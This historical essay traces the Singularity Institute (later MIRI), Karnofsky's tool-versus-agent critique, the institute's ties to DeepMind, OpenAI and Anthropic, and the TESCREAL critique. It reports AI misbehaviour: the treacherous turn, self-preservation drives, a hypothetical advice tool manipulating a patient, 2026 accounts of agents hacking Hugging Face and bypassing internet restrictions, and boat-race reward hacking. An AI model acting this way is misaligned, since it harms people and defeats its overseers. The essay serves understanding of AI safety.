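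Some people who took AGI seriously were more sympathetic. In a published exchange, Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's donors, quoted Moshe Looks, who led AGI work at Google, as telling other developers that they really should listen to Yudkowsky (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011). Philosophers also took up the argument. A journal symposium on Chalmers's 2010 paper had 26 contributions, and he replied to them in *The Singularity*.

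### Karnofsky's review

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had followed the institute for years. In June 2010 he wrote on the GiveWell blog that AI carried enormous risks and it was a shame so many people laughed them off, but that the institute was not a strong choice for donors. He explained why in May 2012 in a long LessWrong post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. GiveWell as a whole declined to recommend the institute, but the detailed arguments were his own. Among those he thanked for commenting on a draft was Dario Amodei, who later led Anthropic.

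Karnofsky doubted that Friendly AI could work. He imagined that the institute had built a superintelligence with an apparently airtight proof of its friendliness, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if the institute switched the machine on. He thought the programmers might fail to express their values in code, or the values might lead to catastrophe even if expressed correctly. The machine might also have the right goal but a faulty picture of the world.

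Karnofsky quoted a comment by Wei Dai that cryptographers, who design secure codes, still publish proofs that turn out to be wrong or rely on the wrong definition of security, even after decades of work in the field. Karnofsky's general point was that complex plans usually fail unless people can test and correct them along the way.

Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for his figure, but a risk that high could arise if a design depended on many things being right. If there are ten, each independent and 80 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 11 per cent. Yudkowsky replied that human values are complicated but not infinitely so, and asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that the most able people would miss something. He also hoped to build an AI that could detect mistakes in its own goals, which would make the ten things less independent.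 Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, agreed that Friendly AI was extremely hard, but thought this counted against the institute only if there was something safer to build.

### Tools and agents

Karnofsky had a safer alternative in mind, a kind of program he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. The program does not drive the car and has no reason to trick anyone into taking its route.

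The tool and the agent he described differ only in their final step. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool explains it to the user, including its likely effects and the main alternatives. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action, and so leave out the action. He distinguished this from locking up a hostile AI, because a tool would want nothing and would not try to escape.

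A tool with general intelligence could then help people design a safe agent, and they could test each idea before relying on it. Karnofsky thought this would probably make the institute's earlier theory unnecessary. He complained that the institute assumed an advanced AI would be an agent, and so was preparing people to build the more dangerous kind.

He also answered three objections from supporters. If an AI had to improve itself, he replied, a tool could do so for a fixed number of rounds and produce another tool. If it needed more data, it could list what to collect and explain why. Some people might build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals, but he saw no reason why anyone that reckless would slow down to use a theory of Friendliness. He thought security measures to stop such people would be more useful.

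The strength of his last answer depends on how much work the theory would add. In 2001 Yudkowsky had expected safety to take at most a tenth as much work as the rest of an AI, and even a hurried builder might accept that. If safety took much more work, Karnofsky would be right that the most reckless builders would ignore the theory.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, argued that a tool hid many of the same problems as an agent. Karnofsky had sketched a program that scored every possible action and reported the best. But even a Rubik's Cube solver can't work this way, because there are too many sequences of moves. By Yudkowsky's account, it took some 30 years of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves. To give better advice than people could, a tool would have to invent such methods itself. Its answers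 would then depend on its search method as well as the user's request.

Explaining the answer would be difficult too. Deep Blue could recommend a chess move, but its full reason for the move was a tree of billions of positions. A tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, but no human expert could check the claim by reading the sequence. If programmers designed the tool to prefer plans that people understand, it would have to predict how users would react to its words.

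In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a LessWrong reader, a patient asks the tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that he will certainly die soon. It has predicted that this news will make him kill himself, which would get rid of the disease at no cost. The tool has only given advice. Yudkowsky meant that the words "just make suggestions" leave out most of what a programmer would have to specify. He did not claim that this exact failure was likely.

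He also disputed that software naturally takes the form of a tool. A computer moves data in its memory without asking, and a car adjusts its own fuel mixture. Trading programs buy and sell shares faster than any person could approve the orders. People notice the software that asks them questions, but much of the rest acts alone because a person would be too slow or add too little. Good, Minsky, Vinge and others who had thought about the problem had not seen the tool as the obvious answer, so he did not think the institute had been negligent in leaving it out.

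Karnofsky responded with the example of AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. He suggested calculating AIXI's best plan, printing it in a readable form, asking what its effects would be and adjusting the program until the plan looked safe. People would then carry out the plan by other means. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only what its sensors will register, and that its internal model of the world could take any form. Its programmers would not know which part of the model stood for a patient or a cure, so they could not give it a goal that referred to either. He said nobody had solved even the much simpler problem of getting such a program to make a particular moving pattern in a toy universe.

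This is a serious difficulty for a program like AIXI, but it does not show that every advisory system would be as dangerous as an agent. Yudkowsky conceded elsewhere in the discussion that the two differed somewhat in safety and that he had not yet worked out exactly what people gain by approving each plan. By then the institute had worked on AI safety for over a decade, so Karnofsky had reason to complain that it had published so little on the question.

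### The wrong problem, or the wrong people

Karnofsky also thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant, unimportant or essentially meaningless. He thought specialised programs might change the world so much before AGI arrived that earlier theories of Friendliness would be useless. He had told Tallinn that some of the institute's work was like trying to design Facebook before the internet existed. He also thought programmers might be unable to separate intelligence from friendliness. Engineers judged Siri, Apple's voice assistant, by how much it helped people, so making it cleverer was nearly the same task as making it more helpful.

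Muehlhauser replied that the institute was not relying on a single theory and wanted to train experts who could judge new designs, including tools, as they appeared. He also said that the danger did not depend on a hard takeoff. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks and would not necessarily do what people liked. They could also become numerous very quickly, because anyone with enough computers could copy the first successful program.

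In Karnofsky's view, this broader mission made the institute harder to support. A donor can check whether a group has solved one well-defined problem, but a donor to a group of general experts has to trust the people. He found several reasons not to:

- The institute had published an enormous amount without answering what he thought were basic objections.
- It had few impressive endorsements. Thiel and Kurzweil supported it, but their talks at the Summits suggested that they disagreed with its main argument.
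- It avoided projects that would test its abilities, such as a commercial product or an achievement that outsiders would recognise.
- Its staff and supporters seemed to think themselves unusually rational without good evidence. Karnofsky enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, but compared them to essays on what makes a good basketball player, which do not show that the writer can play.
- It spent most of its time on things other than AI or the theory of Friendliness.

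He also considered the theft of 2009 a major failure of hiring or financial control.

Some supporters told Karnofsky that the stakes justified a donation even if the institute had only a tiny chance of success. They reasoned that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving seven billion people saves seven lives on average, more than a gift that is certain to save one. Karnofsky rejected this reasoning because it lets anyone beat a rival charity by naming a bigger number. The problem is known as Pascal's mugging, after an essay by Yudkowsky, who also rejected such arguments. The institute held that its chance of making a difference was not tiny.

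Karnofsky advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a fund and wait for a better organisation. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of official replies.

### What the institute conceded and changed

Muehlhauser read a draft of the review before Karnofsky published it. He commented that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but ones the institute had not yet answered clearly in writing. Yudkowsky admitted that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation and had known it. Muehlhauser, who took over with no management experience, recalled that when he telephoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice.

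He did defend how the institute had spent its time. Hiring a research team would take at least a few million dollars a year and enough gifted mathematicians who cared about the problem. The institute had neither, so it had used the blogs, the Summits and Yudkowsky's novel to find them.

The institute had already begun publishing a strategic plan and monthly progress reports. In 2012 it set up a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, to teach reasoning. It then sold the Summit and concentrated on mathematics, and this narrower focus dealt with the complaint about its scattered activities. The review may have sped up these changes, but the new leadership had started reorganising before it was published.

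### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky described his later change of view in two documents in September 2016. The longer one, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, shows that his review had depended heavily on the assumption that important topics attract qualified people. Since few qualified people endorsed the institute, he inferred that computer scientists had a strong counterargument they had not bothered to state. He thought it might be his distinction between tools and agents.

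Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI. Many of them were uninterested in the risks, or afraid of seeming unserious, but had no particular reason for dismissing them. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared the next year, with arguments that Karnofsky considered very similar to the institute's but clearer. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it received a good deal of praise. Russell agreed that aligning a machine's goals with human values was a real problem. The criticisms did not persuade Karnofsky, and none of the researchers he read made his argument about tools. Reports from a conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that the strong counterargument did not exist.

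In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise. The AAAI panel fits his account because it expressed the profession's confidence without publishing the reasons. But the lack of a good counterargument does not make an argument true. Karnofsky still thought much of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible, gave too little weight to testing ideas and learning from the results. He also said he was not certain he had been right to change his mind.

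He also now saw a greater risk that the tool approach would prove infeasible. With reinforcement learning, the method Hibbard had favoured, it may be easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. The neural networks behind the recent advances were also very hard to interpret, so a tool might be unable to show its reasoning as clearly as he had hoped. He thought the institute, by then MIRI, had become better run and more focused. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky made the subject a major priority for Open Philanthropy, which he helped to lead.

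### The tool argument in 2026

For a few years Karnofsky's prediction looked correct. The chatbots that became popular from late 2022 could write, translate, program and discuss almost any subject, but they mostly answered questions and left any action to the user. They became that general without rewriting their own code, which Yudkowsky had thought unlikely for an AI cleverer than people. Their makers trained them to be helpful, so for ordinary uses ability and helpfulness improved together, as Karnofsky had expected.

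Programmers then added the missing last step by connecting the same models to software that lets them run programs, use websites and send messages. Karnofsky was right that the calculation and the action can be separated, but people often prefer to combine them, as Yudkowsky had predicted, because waiting for a person to approve every step is slow. McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Most of these companies want to save time and money. Karnofsky had imagined that anyone who released a powerful agent would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, but using agents is now common practice.

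He was also right that agents are more dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its August investigation that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them. A model that could only propose the attack would have needed a person to carry it out.

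Advice can also do harm, as Yudkowsky's story about the patient suggests. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems had out-argued debating champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. A system with that skill could influence events through its users. People can question the advice, but they cannot reliably check whether the reasons a neural network gives are the ones that produced its answer.

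Companies can still take away an AI's power to act. After another of its agents got around restrictions on internet access in September 2026, OpenAI said it would stop its most capable models from using outside software until it had better safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Without such software, a model can do little more than answer questions, which is close to what Karnofsky proposed in 2012.

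## What the organisations changed: laboratories, vocabulary and funding

When Karnofsky complained in 2012 that few impressive people endorsed the Singularity Institute, its circle had already helped one AI company find its first investor. The founders of two later AI companies knew the institute's argument before starting them. Some people credit the institute with a large part in the rise of these companies, and others blame it for that.

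### DeepMind

Shane Legg, a New Zealander, is the clearest link between the institute and a laboratory. He had worked for Ben Goertzel, and in 2002 he came up with the term "artificial general intelligence", unaware that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997. But his interest in the subject began with Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Legg told TIME that he read the book as a young software engineer and concluded that there was a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028. He went back to university to study AI in 2003. His doctoral thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian namesake.

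By 2009 Legg took the danger seriously but disliked the institute's plan. On Halloween he spoke to about 50 people at a meeting of UKH+, a British transhumanist group. He ended with a slide about the early 2020s called the "Halloween Scenario", which Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, thought deserved a lot of attention. Legg wrote on his blog that year that the institute seemed to trust only a single, centrally coordinated project with a provably correct design. He compared this to betting on one horse and thought it would almost certainly fail. He wanted an organisation that would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team came close to AGI, the focus would shift to making that team's design safe.

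In 2011 he told a LessWrong interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered germ a close second. He said the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI might be 5 per cent or 50 per cent, and that nobody had a good estimate. He also thought raising the alarm could be dangerous, because companies and governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

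Legg met Demis Hassabis at University College London in 2009, and they founded DeepMind the next year with Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis had come to artificial intelligence through chess, video games and neuroscience. Hodson says in the magazine article *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis was already talking in 1997 of one day building a program to beat the best human player of the board game Go. Mallaby (2026) says in *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind based on unusual access to Hassabis, that he "was never part of the Singularity crowd" (quoted in a LessWrong *Book review*).

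Accounts of how DeepMind's founders reached Peter Thiel differ. According to Hodson, Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the 2010 Singularity Summit because he needed one minute with Thiel, who funded it. Business Insider, citing the *New York Times*, says he spent the year preparing what to say. He talked to Thiel about chess, where the bishop and the knight are worth the same but have different strengths, and Thiel agreed to meet all three founders the next day. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, which summarises Mallaby, Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel.

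These accounts are compatible, since Yudkowsky could have made the introduction and Hassabis could then have kept Thiel's attention with chess. Hodson says Thiel put in £1.4 million of the first £2 million, or 70 per cent. Business Insider gives his investment as about $2.25 million, which is the same sum at roughly $1.60 to the pound. Jaan Tallinn invested in two later rounds and ended with about 1 per cent of the company.

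There is good evidence that the institute's conference and contacts helped DeepMind get its first money, but little evidence that they gave Hassabis his ambition. It is less clear whether he could have raised the money elsewhere. Few investors wanted to fund AGI in 2010, and according to *Book review*, Mallaby thinks Thiel liked the idea partly because it was unfashionable. By late 2012, Thiel thought AI had become too expensive and too mainstream, and he refused to invest more.

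Thiel donated to the institute but did not share its main fear. Hodson reports that at the 2009 Summit, Thiel was more worried that the Singularity would take too long. By October 2025, when the New Statesman (2025) reviewed Yudkowsky's book on superintelligence, Thiel had said that regulating AI "hastens the antichrist".

When Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014, the founders also asked for oversight of its AI. Hodson's source described a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that would put any AGI the company built under the control of an ethics board. A founder might want this simply to keep his independence, but few company lawyers in 2014 would have thought to mention AGI, which did not exist. The agreement seems to have achieved little. Millicosm writes that the oversight committee no longer exists and that Google has completely absorbed the company,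 and The Wire, also reviewing Mallaby, describes every such experiment in governing AI as a failure. The safety research lasted longer. Legg led DeepMind's technical work on AGI safety, and in 2023 he put the chance of solving the problem by 2028 at 70 per cent.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Alton quotes the remark about OpenAI in *The end is nigh* as evidence of Yudkowsky's influence.

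Altman's testimony is important evidence because he was one of OpenAI's founders. But he gave no details, and he was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who believed that the launch of OpenAI had badly damaged humanity's chances of survival. Documents from 2014 and 2015 are better evidence, and they point mainly to Nick Bostrom. In August 2014 Elon Musk, another founder, recommended Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that the book was the best thing he had seen on the subject. The people he thanked for reading drafts included Dario Amodei, Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI.

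In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Yudkowsky had reasoned in much the same way about nanotechnology in 2000.

Rivalry also played a part. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind in 2014, but Hassabis sold it to Google. By Mallaby's account, Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman later attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, heard the company's plans and then backed a competitor, and Hassabis saw this as a betrayal. Musk had also quarrelled with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who thought it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing people. The wish to compete with Google might have been reason enough to start a company, but perhaps not a non-profit devoted to safe AGI. Altman recalled, according to Fortune (2025), that AGI was so far outside the mainstream in 2014 that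 people were afraid to talk to him about it.

Anthropic's link to the institute is easier to document. Amodei, who founded the company with colleagues from OpenAI in 2021, had argued with MIRI about its plans in October 2013, at a meeting he attended with Karnofsky and the researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) is the transcript. Karnofsky opened by telling Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser that the three visitors often agreed among themselves that MIRI was following a bad strategy. Amodei therefore knew the institute's argument well but disagreed with it about what to do. Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first investment round of $124 million, had told Karnofsky in their 2011 conversation that the Singularity Institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention (Tallinn and Karnofsky).

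### From "Friendly AI" to "AI alignment"

In 2014 MIRI and Stuart Russell, the co-author of the standard AI textbook, were both looking for a replacement for "Friendly AI", the institute's own term. Neither liked Bostrom's "control problem", because "control" suggested that engineers would have to restrain a machine already heading the wrong way. People at MIRI remember Russell proposing "alignment" in conversation. The drafts of MIRI's new research plan fit this account, since they still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and had changed to "aligned AI" by 20 November. Also in November, Russell published an essay about the "value alignment problem".

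Russell has since said that he did not coin the name. Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter used "value alignment" in a 2002 conference paper, but few researchers cited the paper, and nobody has shown that Russell took the phrase from them.

MIRI and the people around it later did much to spread the term "AI alignment". The researcher Paul Christiano renamed his blog from "AI Control" to "AI Alignment" some time between 2016 and 2018. Rohin Shah started a newsletter on alignment in April 2018, and the Alignment Forum opened that July. OpenAI and DeepMind then used the word for their own research. Russell moved away from it and put "the problem of control" in the subtitle of his 2019 book.

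The meaning changed along with the name. In 2001 "Friendly" described behaviour that benefits people, however the programmers achieved it. Russell used "alignment" to mean giving a machine good goals that defer to people. MIRI's 2016 research plan used "aligned" as shorthand for "aligned with the interests of the operators". One of MIRI's test problems was to have an AI make two strawberries identical down to their cells, without doing anything strange or disruptive. The task needs hardly any moral philosophy, because the goal is uncontroversial. MIRI thought the hard part was getting a powerful machine to do anything specific safely.

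MIRI had practical reasons for the change. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, was producing systems harder to analyse and aim than Yudkowsky had expected in 2001, and was advancing too fast for anyone to work out coherent extrapolated volition first. But an AI that reliably serves its operators will also serve operators with bad aims. Yudkowsky worried that young researchers would come to see alignment as making AI useful to powerful people. Hibbard had raised the same danger in 2003.

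### What "Superintelligence" took from the 2000s

*Superintelligence* reached many people who had never followed the mailing lists. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* cites it as the source for several standard terms, including "instrumental convergence" and "indirect normativity". Bostrom coined most of these terms, though many of the ideas were older.

| Idea in the book | Earlier versions |
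|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion: a rapid rise from modest to superhuman ability | Good, 1965; Yudkowsky, 1996 |
| Instrumental convergence: almost any final goal gives an AI reasons to protect itself and gather resources | Yudkowsky, 2001; Steve Omohundro, 2008 |
| Indirect normativity: telling an AI how to find out what people value, without listing the values | Yudkowsky, 2001 and 2004; Bostrom, 2003 |
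| Treacherous turn: an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong | Yudkowsky's replies to Hibbard, 2003 and 2006 |

Bostrom organised these ideas, set out the objections to each, compared the ways of controlling a machine and added new ideas. One example is "incentive wrapping", which means writing into an AI's goals an extra reward for the people who helped to create it. He also used an imaginary lever, the "macrostructural development accelerator", to ask whether it would be good to slow technological change as a whole.

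Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is strong evidence of the Singularity Institute's influence because it cites Yudkowsky's work and discusses coherent extrapolated volition by name. Musk, Altman and Karnofsky all praised the book, so a businessman who had never heard of the institute could act on an argument its staff had worked out a decade earlier.

### Later grants

In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million for safety research to the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had helped the physicist Max Tegmark start the year before. The donation was more than the Singularity Institute had received in its first twelve years. The money paid for 37 projects, most of them at universities, and MIRI received $250,000.

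Open Philanthropy became the largest funder. Its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Muehlhauser joined its staff after leaving MIRI in 2015. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to start a centre led by Russell at Berkeley. It also gave MIRI $500,000 that year, but expressed strong reservations about MIRI's research. In 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. MIRI received $3.75 million later that year, and Bostrom's institute at Oxford received £13.3 million in 2018.

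Donors had thus accepted much of the institute's account of the problem but gave most of their money to other people to work on it. In his 2016 explanation, Karnofsky credited Bostrom's book and AI researchers he had met, so the institute's effect on these grants was mostly indirect.

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, finds that the resulting community was held together by web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research and prize competitions, and that its members had spread into companies, universities and policy groups. Much of this began on a small scale with LessWrong, the visiting fellows and *The Uncertain Future*. Shared funders and forums help a new field grow, but they also bring back the old worry about a closed circle, now with much more money involved.

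### Did they hasten the AI they warned about?

The charge that the campaigners sped up AI rests on a sequence of events. The institute's conference helped DeepMind find Thiel. DeepMind's success and its sale to Google led Musk and Altman to start OpenAI, and people who left OpenAI started Anthropic. By Mallaby's account, OpenAI hurried out ChatGPT in late 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. He concludes that once consumers embraced it, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Hassabis told him a few months later that the companies were at war. All three companies had founders who feared uncontrolled AI and thought it safer to join the race than to leave it to others.

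The institute also helped fund Goertzel's OpenCog, and its Summits did more to attract people to AGI than to warn them about it. Yudkowsky thinks OpenAI's launch did enormous harm, and he does not dispute that people from his own circle helped bring it about.

The main evidence against the charge is technical. The present boom started with AlexNet, an image-recognition program that Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory at the University of Toronto built in 2012. It ran a neural network, a decades-old idea, on graphics chips made for video games. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Neither depended on the institute, and until 2023 Hinton thought Legg's forecast of human-level AI "pretty crazy". Large companies also wanted AI for their own reasons. Page had said he built Google solely to found an AI company, and Facebook offered more for DeepMind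 than Google did.

A series of real influences can still have a small combined effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that there was a 30 per cent chance that DeepMind would never have started without the institute's circle, and a 50 per cent chance that OpenAI would never have started without DeepMind. By this route, the chance that OpenAI would never have started without the institute's circle was 0.30 × 0.50, or 15 per cent. Altman's reading of Bostrom and Yudkowsky would raise that figure. Even without OpenAI, though, most of its researchers would have worked on AI somewhere else.

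Another defence is that the campaigners did help to start these companies, and that this was good because the most advanced AI would otherwise have come from financial firms or from technology companies whose leaders had never thought about the danger. The safeguards that DeepMind's founders designed did not hold, which weakens this defence. But OpenAI and DeepMind did build up safety teams early, and a company whose founders had never heard the argument that AI could be dangerous would probably not have done so.

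The campaigners probably brought forward the open race to build AGI by a few years. They had much less effect on the methods, chips and money that made the race possible. If Yudkowsky is right about how that race will end, losing even a few years is a serious loss.

### The critique by Gebru and Torres

A more fundamental criticism concerns the movement's values. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (*First Monday*, April 2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres asked why so many people treat building AGI as an obvious goal. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means a belief in remaking life and spreading it through space, and longtermism is the view that protecting the far future is among the most important moral tasks.

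Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share people and ideas, and that their values descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, according to the abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society. They think that racist, sexist and ableist attitudes survive in the movement, and that the promise of utopia and the threat of extinction both serve to justify expensive or harmful projects. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that the people who promote AI and the people who expect it to kill everyone have a common origin. Gebru and Torres also object on practical grounds that engineers can test a system built for a specific use but cannot properly test something as undefined as "AGI", so "safe AGI" is not a meaningful engineering goal.

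The history supports part of this. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society. The Singularity Institute and Bostrom's own groups grew out of the transhumanist circles of the 1990s, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* describes 2000 to 2012 as a period of "close connections with transhumanism". Bostrom's racist email of 1996 is the best-known evidence of the attitudes Gebru and Torres have in mind. His 2002 paper on existential risk also listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children until civilisation declined. He thought it unlikely to matter, because measured IQ was rising and genetic engineering would arrive sooner. Several people who now want to halt AI, including Yudkowsky, hope researchers will use the time to make people more intelligent, so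 that a later generation can solve the problem.

James Hughes of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023, after Gebru and Torres began publicising the term TESCREAL. They compared Gebru and Torres's argument to a conspiracy theory and complained that it ignored left-wing transhumanists such as Hughes. Others point out that the seven movements disagree about much. The Extropians wanted rapid progress with little government, while MIRI wants governments to stop the most advanced AI projects. Transhumanists also distinguish their defence of individual choice from the eugenicists' forced sterilisations. That difference matters, but a person can reject coercion and still rank people by intelligence.

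The critique is stronger evidence about who joined the movement, and what they hoped for, than about whether AI is dangerous. Omohundro's argument that a chess robot would resist being switched off does not depend on its designer's views on human enhancement. To show that the danger is unreal, critics would have to find a fault in that argument. Like MIRI, Gebru and Torres hold that nobody knows how to check whether a superintelligence would be safe, and conclude that companies should not be building one.

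### Would it have happened anyway?

The worry about a machine's goals would have arisen without the Singularity Institute. Good had described it in 1959. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people who use a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. Engineers would also have met the problem in their own work. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to drive in circles hitting targets because this scored more points than finishing the race.

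Omohundro's argument was only partly independent of the institute's work, and it is now impossible to tell how much he worked out alone. He ran his own company working on self-improving software, and he derived his "drives" from the economic theory of rational choice, in which an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising a single quantity and so has a reason to prevent anyone from changing that quantity. But he spoke at the institute's Summit in 2007, before he published the paper, and Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in 2001.

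Russell has a stronger claim to have reached his views independently. The first edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig, published in 1995, had a section on what would happen if AI research succeeded. In 1998 he proposed that a machine could learn what people want by observing their behaviour, an idea that later became central to his approach to safety. He was the most respected AI researcher to take up the cause in 2014, and he would very likely have reached some version of it unaided. However, the 2009 edition of the textbook discussed Yudkowsky and Omohundro by name, so he had known the institute's version for years before he began campaigning.

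Legg got his forecast from Kurzweil, and Hibbard developed his own proposals for machine values while arguing against the institute's. Neither campaigned as the institute did. Tallinn is the clearest case of someone who might never have become involved without the institute. He told Karnofsky that it had introduced him to the problem, and reported that the AI developers he had spoken to did not necessarily know about it. He later helped found and fund several organisations, including the Cambridge centre for existential risk.

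The best reason to think the institute made a difference is that almost nobody worked on the problem for forty years after Good and Wiener had stated it clearly. The institute had people working on it full time and kept looking for more. In 2023, after seeing what the new systems could do, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in the field, changed their minds about how soon human-level AI would arrive. Their warnings would probably have made the danger a public issue that year even without the institute. But governments and companies would have found far fewer people who had already spent years studying it.
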